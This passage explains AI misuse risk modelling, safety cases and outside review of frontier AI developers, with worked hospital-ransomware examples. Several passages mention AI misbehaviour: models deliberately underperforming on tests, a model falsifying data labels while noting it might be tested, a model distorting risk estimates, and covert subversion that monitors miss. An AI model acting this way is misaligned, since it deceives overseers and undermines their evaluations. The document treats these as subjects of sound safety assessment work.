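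That seems sensible for the hospital developer, because the two methods assess different things. STPA assesses risk by how well the controls keep a system within safe limits, not by the probability of failure, so it cannot show whether the developer meets a limit of one top event a year. But it can reveal that the barriers in the calculation are less independent than they look. Suppose a feedback line in the control diagram shows that the monitoring team mostly reviews accounts that the classifier has flagged. An attacker who gets past the classifier is then also unlikely to attract the team's attention. Because both barriers can fail from this common cause, the developer would need to replace the figure of 1 in 1,000 with a much higher one.

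## Risk models built from elicited numbers

A developer can use a bow tie with failure rates to estimate how many attackers get past its safeguards in a year. Whether harm stays within a set limit also depends on how many people try, how much the AI improves their chances and how much damage they do. A quantitative risk model assigns a number to each of these quantities and multiplies them. The most detailed examples for AI come from SaferAI, a research organisation. Murray and colleagues describe SaferAI's general method, which uses the IDEA protocol to question experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

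### From a scenario to a number

The analysts first defined scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. From 560 possible combinations, they kept nine that were realistic and likely to become worse with AI, most of which had been common in the past. In one, a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a firm with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in its public website. The group steals and encrypts the firm's data and hopes for a ransom of about $100,000.

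They then split the risk into four factors:

Expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the chances of completing each step. The analysts take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and estimate the chance of completing each one given success at the one before. Small improvements at each step therefore compound. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds 60% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 8% of the time. If AI raises the chance of completing each step to 70%, the whole attack succeeds about 17% of the time.

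The analysts next set a baseline, the value of every factor without useful help from AI. They take these values from police statistics, security firms' reports and past cases, and a specialist reviews them. To check that reviewers pay attention, the analysts falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This is reassuring, but it tested only one person, and a reviewer who catches a planted error may still stay close to the other numbers they were shown.

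To estimate what AI changes, the analysts measure its abilities with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. For each factor, experts see about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they imagine an AI that can solve that task and all easier ones but nothing much harder, and estimate the factor if attackers had full use of that AI. For the ransomware scenario, each expert made 50 estimates in each of two rounds, and gave a range and reasons for every estimate. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.

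Finally, a computer combines the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. It picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, multiplies the values and records the result. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of yearly harm instead of a single figure.

For the hospital example, a simple version with invented numbers might look like this:

| Factor | Without AI | With unrestricted AI |
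|---|---|---|
| Attacking groups | 10 | 20 |
| Attempts per group each year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.5% | 1% |
| Operations cancelled per success | 300 | 300 |
| Expected cancelled operations a year | 150 | 600 |

The AI therefore adds 450 cancelled operations a year. It doubles both the number of groups and their success rate, which quadruples the harm.

### Adding a safeguard to the model

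SaferAI's nine risk models leave out AI safeguards. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full use of the AI, because determined people could still get past the protections of leading AI models in 2025. To include safeguards, they suggest multiplying by one more factor, the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted access.

That factor should apply only to the harm that AI adds. If the hospital developer's safeguards give one attacker in ten unrestricted access, the AI adds 45 cancelled operations a year instead of 450, and the total is 195. Multiplying the whole 600 by a tenth would give 60, which is fewer than the 150 that attackers would cause without AI.

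A single access probability also doesn't account for differences in skill. If safeguards stop 90% of groups but the remaining 10% are the most skilled, they will remove much less than 90% of the added harm. A developer could instead model each safeguard's effect on the specific factor it changes. For example, refusals may discourage some groups from trying, closing accounts limits the number of attempts, and a hospital's offline backups reduce the damage. Experts would then estimate each factor with and without the relevant safeguard.

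The models leave out most of the ways defenders might respond to AI, on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt it faster. A reader of SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* objected that a very profitable attack attracts many more attackers, and that heavy losses make firms improve their defences. The reply was that this is true, but that asking experts for the total risk would probably be no better, since they would have to work out these reactions in their heads.

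### What the nine models found

"Current AI" in these models means the best published benchmark results in October 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of Cybench, and OpenAI's o3 had solved 12.5% of BountyBench.

| Quantity | Effect of current AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Expected yearly harm | higher in seven of nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | higher in seven of nine, but not for state espionage or for data theft with bought passwords |
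| Number of attacks | largest increases for phishing and data theft, a decrease for state espionage |

An AI able to solve every task in both benchmarks would raise the expected harm further. No single factor explained the increases across all the scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the main one. Neither amateurs nor professionals consistently gained more from AI, so a developer cannot assume that a safeguard aimed at amateurs covers most of the added risk.

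These results are less reliable than they look, because human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, the ransomware attack on a smaller firm. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five imaginary security specialists, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. In the scenario that both estimated, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. But its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk based on the humans' estimates was in some cases more than ten times the increase based on Claude's.

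In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, current AI appeared to reduce the harm. The language model's explanation was that AI tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Part of the decrease, however, came from the way it stated its uncertainty. For quantities such as damage, the simulation uses a distribution with this average:

Average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

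Expected damage can fall even when the most likely value rises, if the range narrows. Suppose the baseline damage is most likely $1 million but could be anywhere from $0.1 million to $15 million, which gives an average of about $3.2 million. If the language model then raises the most likely value to $1.2 million but narrows the range to $0.5–2.5 million, the average falls by more than half, to $1.3 million. Murray and colleagues noticed this pattern in several scenarios.

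They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and recommend using the models for comparisons, such as which attacks deserve attention first. The comparisons also need care, because the ranking of two scenarios can change when one has a narrow range and the other a wide one.

### How errors multiply

When a model multiplies uncertain numbers, the uncertainty of the result depends on whether their errors are related. Suppose the hospital developer thinks each of its four estimates is 90% likely to be within a factor of three of the true value. For the number of attacking groups, that means a range of 7 to 60.

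Suppose a risk model multiplies four estimates, each uncertain by a factor of 3 either way. If the errors are independent, an estimate that is too high will often offset one that is too low. Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, and independent errors in a sum grow with the square root of the number of terms. The square root of four is two, so the product is uncertain by a factor of 3², or 9, either way. If the errors all go in the same direction, the product is uncertain by a factor of 3⁴, or 81.

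Suppose the developer's limit is 2,000 cancelled operations a year. The table assumes that the possible values form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 600:

| | Errors independent | Errors move together |
|---|---|---|
| 90% range, cancelled operations a year | 67 to 5,400 | 7 to 48,600 |
| Chance that the true figure is above 2,000 | 18% | 33% |
| Average of the possible values | about 1,500 | about 21,000 |

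The central estimate of 600 is well within the limit in both columns. But if the limit applies to expected harm, it should be compared with the average, which very bad possibilities raise. On that measure, the developer meets the limit if its errors are independent and exceeds it tenfold if they move together. Whoever sets a limit therefore has to specify which figure it applies to. The model would fail a rule such as "no more than a 5% chance of exceeding 2,000" in both cases.

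The errors in a model of AI misuse are probably correlated to some extent. Experts who underestimate how capable an AI is are likely to underestimate how many attackers it attracts, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Murray and colleagues capture some of this by drawing all the factors in each simulated run from the same expert, so that a pessimist's estimates are used together. But they do not model the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although easier attacks should attract more people. They also expect their method to underestimate the total harm when rare, enormous losses account for much of it.

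Modelling every link between factors is hard. Jackson and colleagues, who reported on a workshop of 22 specialists, point out that five factors have ten possible pairs and ten factors have 45. Someone would have to estimate how strongly each pair is related, and those estimates would be uncertain too. A simpler check is to run the model twice, once with independent errors and once with fully linked errors, and see whether the decision changes.

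### From a benchmark score to a probability

The weakest step in the method is the one from a test score to what criminals would achieve. No data connect the two directly, so this step relies entirely on the experts' opinions.

Those opinions differ a great deal. In an earlier SaferAI study, two panels of experts estimated the chance that a criminal group could develop working malware with help from AI at five levels of ability. Both started from a 25% chance without AI. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, calculate that the panels' averages differed by 16.6 percentage points across the five levels, which is two-thirds of the baseline, for only one step of an attack. Some individual answers were also strange. In the ransomware study, one expert gave an AI-assisted value only a third as high as the baseline, apparently because they overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same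 answer for every level of AI.

Neither benchmark tests social engineering, which means tricking people into handing over money or access. Yet the largest increase in the nine models was for phishing, which depends on it. The increase may be real, since language models write persuasive emails, but a score on software flaws is weak evidence of it.

Reducing a real AI's results to a single level of ability introduces another distortion, because the method assumes that an AI able to solve a hard task can solve all the easier ones, which isn't true of actual systems. SaferAI ranked BountyBench's problems from 1, the easiest, to 47. OpenAI's o3 had solved problems 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, and these ranks add up to 113. The analysts then added the ranks from 1 upward and stopped at 14, the last point where the total was below 113. They therefore modelled o3 as able to solve problems 1 to 14 and none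 of the harder ones. The real o3 had failed most of those 14 and solved three much harder problems. It would have been more useful than the modelled version to a criminal who needed only the skill behind problem 41.

A benchmark result can also be too low because testers did not draw out an AI's full ability, or because the AI deliberately underperformed. Murray and colleagues note that such an error would lower the estimates in every scenario at once, and that its probability could matter more than anything else in the model. The opposite error is also possible. In the laboratory trial of novices, systems that did very well on written virology tests gave little measurable help with practical lab work.

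Data on actual damage are unlikely to correct errors in the link quickly. Murray and colleagues argue that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, something is clearly wrong with the model. But GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* reports that nobody could directly detect a modest increase due to AI, because victims report too little and definitions change too often. A more practical test is to predict the results of uplift trials, which Murray and colleagues plan to do.

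### Language models as the experts

A panel of experts can take a month of part-time work to fill in one risk model, and an AI developer may need dozens of models and new estimates for every release. This is the main reason to use language models in place of human experts. Lorenz and Fritz have examined the idea most closely. Fritz also worked on SaferAI's cyber models, so the two projects are not fully independent.

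Their system, Scalable Delphi, follows the ordinary Delphi procedure with a language model in every role. Five copies of the model receive different professional identities, such as a malware analyst, a former intelligence officer and a compliance manager. Each reads the same evidence and gives an estimate, a range and reasons. Another copy mediates by summarising the answers between rounds. The system then takes the mean or median of the final estimates.

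To test accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz used questions with known answers. They hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to predict it from the other systems' scores. On three benchmarks, predictions from panels using GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. Their average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other systems. A weaker model, Llama 4 Maverick, reached a correlation of only 0.74 on one benchmark.

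This is good evidence that language models can predict benchmark scores, but the skill may not extend to the questions that matter for risk. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the AI systems and the benchmarks, the correlations on two benchmarks became negative, and most of the accuracy returned once they revealed the systems' names. The panels' predictions therefore relied largely on prior information about how strong each system was. Plenty has been published on that, but far less on how many criminal groups would take up ransomware if it became easier. The test also used a single round of answers, so it does not show whether the Delphi discussion helps.

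When a question has no known answer, language models' estimates can only be compared with those of human experts, who may also be wrong. In the ransomware scenario, the language models' probability estimates were close to the experts', but their estimates of the number of attackers and attempts were not. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates of uplift were higher than the experts' at high levels of AI ability, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5's had been lower in SaferAI's own study. In a separate exercise on melting ice sheets, the language models' median estimates for 2050 under strong warming were about half the experts' median. The two groups' estimates were generally closest near a known starting point and furthest apart far from it, where a developer assessing a new hazard most needs help.

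The panellists' ranges are also too narrow. In the benchmark test, they contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time. A panel of five identities is also not equivalent to five experts, because in the ransomware scenario the estimates depended less on the identity than on the language model. Estimates from one language model with different identities initially differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, and by 0.5 points after the mediator's summary. Estimates from the same identity on two different language models still differed by 4.4 points. A developer that wants to see disagreement should therefore use several language models and keep the answers they give before the mediator's summary.

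One clear advantage of the system is that an analyst can inspect and repeat everything. In the ransomware scenario, both panels gave oddly low figures for the ransom. Their written reasoning showed that most panellists had multiplied two numbers listed in the instructions, a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000, when the question concerned only the payment. With clearer wording, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. Repeating a human panel to fix one ambiguous sentence would have taken weeks. But the discrepancy stood out because there were human answers to compare with, and most future risk models will not have them.

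Specialists at the 2026 workshop were divided over using language models as experts. Jackson and colleagues report strong interest in testing the idea, because suitable people are scarce. The main doubt was circularity, since an AI would be estimating the danger of systems like itself. A more capable model might recognise the purpose of the questions and distort its answers. Its training data could also bias its estimates, and officials may not trust them even if they are accurate. Jackson and colleagues favour combining language models with human oversight. The hospital developer could, for example, use human experts for the two or three factors that most affect the result and language models for the rest.

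### The argument about numbers

People who favour quantitative models argue that stating a number makes the assumptions behind it visible. If a developer writes that AI doubles the number of attacking groups, a police analyst can say that the multiplier should be 1.2 and explain why. Numbers also let analysts compare a risk with a limit. In aviation, for example, the US regulator requires failures that would bring down an aircraft to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

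Building the model can be useful even before anyone fills in the numbers. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* divides the risk into attackers' capability, their willingness and the damage. The main bottleneck it identifies is developing a way to break into widely used software without any action by the user. An AI developer could concentrate its tests and safeguards on that step.

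Critics reply that the numbers make guesses look more precise than they are. Specialists at the workshop doubted that more detail is worthwhile when the data are poor, because a detailed model can look accurate while its result depends on a few weak assumptions. A set of scenarios is also never complete, so many current methods may give only a lower bound on the total risk, as Jackson and colleagues observe. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high, or help to rank safeguards, but it cannot show that a risk is acceptably low. This is a serious problem for a developer that wants to use such a model to justify a release.

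Both sides can find support in the history of nuclear power. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). According to Jackson and colleagues, it was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a complex system. The study estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and its summary compared the danger to the public with that from meteorites.

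In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported that it considered the method sound and wanted regulators to use it more. The group could not tell whether the meltdown estimate was too high or too low, but it was certain that the study had understated the uncertainty. It also criticised the summary as a poor description of the study. In January 1979, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not consider the overall risk figure reliable.

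Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling. WASH-1400 had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on. Its estimate of the total risk was unreliable, but its ranking of causes had identified a neglected danger. Engineers might not have produced that ranking without trying to put numbers on each path to an accident.

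The commission's next major study, NUREG-1150, covered five nuclear plants and appeared in its final form in 1990. Critics had objected to how its 1987 draft used expert judgment, so the commission repeated that work with a more formal procedure and reported results as ranges rather than single figures. Lorenz and Fritz note that several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over a number of years. The improvement supports SaferAI's argument in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* that imperfect first estimates are worth publishing because they invite specific corrections.

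The comparison with AI is limited because AI developers lack the component failure records that nuclear analysts had, and could release and replace several generations of models during a study as long as NUREG-1150. Nuclear regulators also combined probability estimates with fixed requirements, such as a design that must withstand a specified failure however unlikely it is. Touzet and colleagues found this combination in all five fields they compared: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They want AI regulators to do the same, but concede that developers cannot yet give such firm guarantees.

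## Written safety arguments and outside review

A risk model gives a developer an estimate of harm but no reason to believe it. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and defence give such reasons in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer writes it before a major decision, such as a release. A reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and a board or regulator then makes the decision.

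A safety case makes the main claim that the system is safe enough. It supports this with sub-claims that would together make the main claim true, evidence for each sub-claim, and reasoning that links the evidence to the claims. Its scope specifies who may use the system, with which safeguards and for how long. The burden of proof is on the developer, so a reviewer should treat the system as unsafe until the developer has shown otherwise.

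### A safety case for the hospital example

Suppose the hospital developer will accept an average of one top event a year, meaning one attack in which the model gives enough help to break into a hospital's systems. With 200 attempts a year, it meets this limit if no more than 0.5% of attempts get past all three safeguards. Its top claim is that the model will be safe enough, by this standard, for the next 12 months. The claim needs at least five sub-claims:

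| Sub-claim | Evidence | What rests on judgment |
|---|---|---|
| The analysis covers every important path to a break-in | Bow tie, STPA, records of past attacks | Whether a path is missing |
| Attackers will make no more than 200 attempts | Closed accounts, police and security reports | How many attempts nobody noticed |
| No more than 0.5% of attempts will succeed | 1,000 test attacks on the whole system, one of which succeeded | Whether the testers resemble real attackers |
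| The safeguards will keep working this well | Monthly retests, rules for changing settings | How fast attackers will adapt |
| One top event a year is acceptable | Benefits to customers, views of hospitals | Almost all of it |

The test attacks are the strongest part of the argument. With one success in 1,000, the developer can be 95% confident that the testers' true success rate is below about 0.47%, which is just within the limit. With two successes, the upper bound would be 0.63%, too high to support the sub-claim. But the calculation applies only to people like the testers. If real attackers succeed twice as often, the upper bound becomes 0.94%, or nearly two top events a year, and more tests by the same people would not reveal the problem.

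In a safety case, the developer has to write down the step from "one test attack in 1,000 succeeded" to "real attackers will succeed less than once in 200 attempts", and a reviewer can challenge that step. The developer could rate the same risk yellow on a risk matrix without giving a reason, or draw all three barriers on a bow tie without arguing that they are enough.

### The Nimrod safety case

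On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the fire probably started when escaped fuel touched a very hot air pipe.

The aircraft had a safety case, prepared between 2001 and 2005 by the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence's project team, that should have revealed this danger. Haddon-Cave found that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems presented its work as complete although it had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified. The project team then rated the fire hazard from the hot pipe as tolerable.

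People who start from a conclusion tend to look for evidence that confirms it and to stop once they have some. The analysts relied on thirty years of flying, which was real evidence about common faults but weak evidence about a rare fire, when they should have examined the pipe. Requiring a document to conclude that "the aircraft is safe" makes this worse, because its writers have a reason to collect support for that claim and little reason to look for objections.

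The defence company QinetiQ was the project's independent adviser, but according to Haddon-Cave it approved BAE Systems' work without reading the reports.

Haddon-Cave proposed calling such documents "risk cases" and making them short, easy to understand and written by people who know the system rather than by contractors. Changing the name alone would probably make little difference. Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, went further in a 2011 paper on safety cases, proposing that analysts try to show that a system is unsafe. The hospital developer could give a second team that task, pay it for every route it finds past the safeguards, and include its best attack in the safety case.

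### Safety cases for AI

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an AI model in which unacceptable risk means at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Ruling out a higher rate by observation, with 95% confidence, would take about 30 million years without such an event, so the sketch relies on an inability argument, which holds that the model could not cause such harm even if someone tried, because tests show it has not crossed certain capability limits. Experts choose those limits, so the precise target ultimately depends on their judgment. Buhl and colleagues say the sketch is only an illustration and might not be sound.

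An inability argument no longer works once a model has the dangerous ability. The developer must then argue that its safeguards are effective, as in the hospital example. According to Buhl and colleagues, the safety case must also explain why following the developer's safety policy keeps the risk acceptable, not just show that the developer followed it.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers collect evidence about safeguards from internal teams, outside attackers and bug bounties, which reward people for reporting weaknesses. They consider how easily someone could bypass a safeguard, whether another would catch what it misses, and how it performs in different products. They then judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. The Forum reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun exploring structured ways to estimate residual risk from test results. This step,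 the most important in the hospital's safety case, therefore has the least established method.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It conceded that making them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation is hard, because each new level of ability brings complex behaviour that nobody designed.

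It is also uncertain how well safety cases work in other industries. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence of their effectiveness, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. Practitioners' opinions may be a poor guide, since people who worked on the Nimrod's safety case might have called it effective in 2005, the year before one of the aircraft caught fire and crashed.

### Stating confidence in the argument

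A persuasive safety case can still leave its authors with doubts. Suppose the hospital developer is 95% sure of each of its first four sub-claims, which concern facts and not values. If its doubts are independent, it should be about 81% sure that all four are true. The figure could range from 80% to 95%, depending on how the doubts overlap.

The developer also has to consider what happens if the argument is wrong. Suppose there would be one top event a year if the argument is right, and ten if it is wrong because the safeguards share a weakness. At 80% confidence, the expected number is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10, or 2.8 a year. Even at 95% confidence it is 1.45, still above the limit of one. To meet the limit on average, the developer has to argue for a rate well below it.

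In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to put such numbers on an argument that an AI model was not capable enough to be dangerous in cyberattacks. They found the numbers hard to justify, but the attempt improved the argument. They also proposed a way to rank "defeaters", or reasons an argument might fail, so that developers investigate the most important ones first. They used language models in a Delphi procedure to estimate confidence in the lowest-level claims. Other people can repeat this procedure, but language models have given ranges that were too narrow in tests with known answers.

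*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, by the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2017), had already reviewed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments from other fields. It showed that the methods could give implausible results and called for more validation before anyone relied on them. A list of defeaters, with what the developer did about each, is therefore more useful to a decision-maker than a single percentage. For the hospital, one defeater is that the testers gave up after a day when a criminal group would have continued for a month, which the developer can investigate directly.

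### What reviewers need to see

Reviewers have often had only brief access to a finished model. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's Astra. The model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples, it wrote that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rate was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, given this awareness and the short testing time.

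*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), also by Apollo Research, adds that serious problems can arise inside a company long before release, and that the risk depends on the company's procedures as well as on the model. The hospital developer's reviewer would need to see the monitoring team's logs, including how many alerts nobody read, and to interview its staff. An outsider who could only send requests to the model would learn about refusals and the classifier but almost nothing about account monitoring.

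Reviewers also need to be free to publish. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text, so readers cannot tell whether the staff would have approved a harsher version.

### Reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

The fullest public record of outside review concerns Anthropic, which publishes regular Risk Reports on the catastrophic risks from its models. The practice grew out of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. METR reviewed an unredacted version and agreed. METR also saw the unredacted text of a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions.

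The next review was more critical. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating scientific research. Because the model did too well on most of the relevant tests for them to be informative, the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in the survey:

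- The main question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "<50% chance", so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.
- A heading in the survey referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see", which could have influenced the answers.
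- Five employees initially gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, but not the employees whose answers were reassuring.

Checking only the unwelcome answers is a mild form of looking for confirming evidence, which undermined the Nimrod's safety case. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five people, but it had received only summaries of the conversations.

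In the original version of its review, METR (2026) also pointed out a factual error. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted the missing response as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and published a second version of the review that took the correction into account.

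METR still agreed that the risk was very low, though the report's argument was inadequate and METR had to supply the missing evidence. It said that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the report's evidence, but its own tests and months of public use had given no sign that the model could automate research. The review took two months, from 6 March to publication on 8 May, and its conclusions did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model.

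METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the August 2026 report that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but not yet by a factor of two, while the private version said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The uncertainty in such an estimate is much larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2, so "less than two" gave readers the false impression that the speedup was clearly below two.

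For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access to private data. It reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still list the kinds of evidence removed, so outsiders know how much they are taking on trust, but they cannot repeat the analysis.

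*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers another section of the August report. The reviewers had only the internal report to work from, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Such a review can find gaps in the reasoning but cannot establish whether the safeguards work as the report describes.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

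Embedded assessors work inside a company for weeks or months. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators access similar to employees'. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims they will assess, all of which concern subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developers:

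1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These could be the sub-claims of a safety case, and the third depends on the fourth. If OpenAI could not detect the reasoning behind subversion, its failure to find any attempts would be much weaker evidence that there were none. This design follows Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which proposes that reviewers try to verify or falsify developers' specific claims.

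METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own monitors missed. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz considers this closer to contract work than to an outside assessment.

Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, published the terms of its assessment with OpenAI in unusual detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, from early December, to a handful of models and selected internal evaluations. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI pays for computing and provides equipment and office space. OpenAI also approves the individual staff and decides on requests for more access. Refusing payment removes one reason to be lenient. However, Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a larger assessment in early 2027, and a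 reviewer who hopes to be invited back still has a reason to be lenient.

The companies' remaining control over publication varies:

| Review | What the reviewers could examine | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | The model, its raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | Approval of the text |
| METR on Anthropic's February report | The report and some private evidence | Veto and redaction, neither used |
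| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic's August report | The internal report only | Veto and redaction, neither used |
| METR on the pace of research at Anthropic | Extensive private data | Redaction, used on most of the key evidence |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, evaluations and transcripts | Redaction, and no results on internal-only models |

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer in the hospital example mentioned that staff switch the classifier off during busy periods, the reviewer could publish this only with the developer's confirmation or other proof. The reviewer could still disclose that the developer had refused to confirm something.

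Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than Sam Altman promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues the promise has not been met. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* had recommended continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least quarterly, and a six-week visit falls well short of that.

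Transluce can appeal disagreements with OpenAI about access or redactions to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the safety policy. The outside reviewer cannot stop a release under either arrangement, so its influence depends on whether directors, regulators or the public act on what it writes.

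### What reviewers catch and what they share

METR's reviews show that outsiders can find errors that a company missed, but not how many errors the outsiders miss. Experiments with planted errors can measure that. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent medical journal reviewers papers with nine major errors added. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper, and training made little difference to how many they detected.

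If each reviewer finds about 29% of errors, three reviewers who miss errors independently would together find about 64%. If all three missed the same errors, they would together still find only about 29%. These percentages come from reviews of journal articles and may not apply to reviewers who spend months inside a company, but independence matters in both cases.

The main objection to the present reviewers is that they are too close to the companies they review. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, partly because it has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns more broadly that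 a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect companies more than people.

METR's criticisms of the February report are evidence that it does not simply favour Anthropic. Shared assumptions are harder to detect than favouritism, because a reviewer who holds them would not think to question them. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall judgment of catastrophic risk in 2025, in its review of the February 2026 report and again that November. This agreement is consistent with Anthropic being right, but also with both organisations overlooking the same danger. METR has acknowledged that it lacked the expertise in weapons and cybersecurity to investigate whether automated AI research would be an early sign of danger in those fields.

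The hospital developer could reduce the problem by choosing a second reviewer from another field, such as a hospital security manager or an insurer who handles ransomware claims. It could also plant a few errors in the draft safety case, as SaferAI did with the probabilities it sent to a specialist, and publish how many each reviewer found. If a reviewer missed most of them, their approval of the rest of the case would give the developer little reason for confidence.

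## Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

A reviewer who agrees with a developer that a model carries a 1% risk still needs a standard for judging whether 1% is too much. Developers publish their standards in safety frameworks, which describe the abilities they consider dangerous, the safeguards those abilities require and who decides whether the safeguards are enough. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such a framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

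### Three kinds of threshold

Discussions of these frameworks often confuse three things:

- A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm that a decision-maker will accept.
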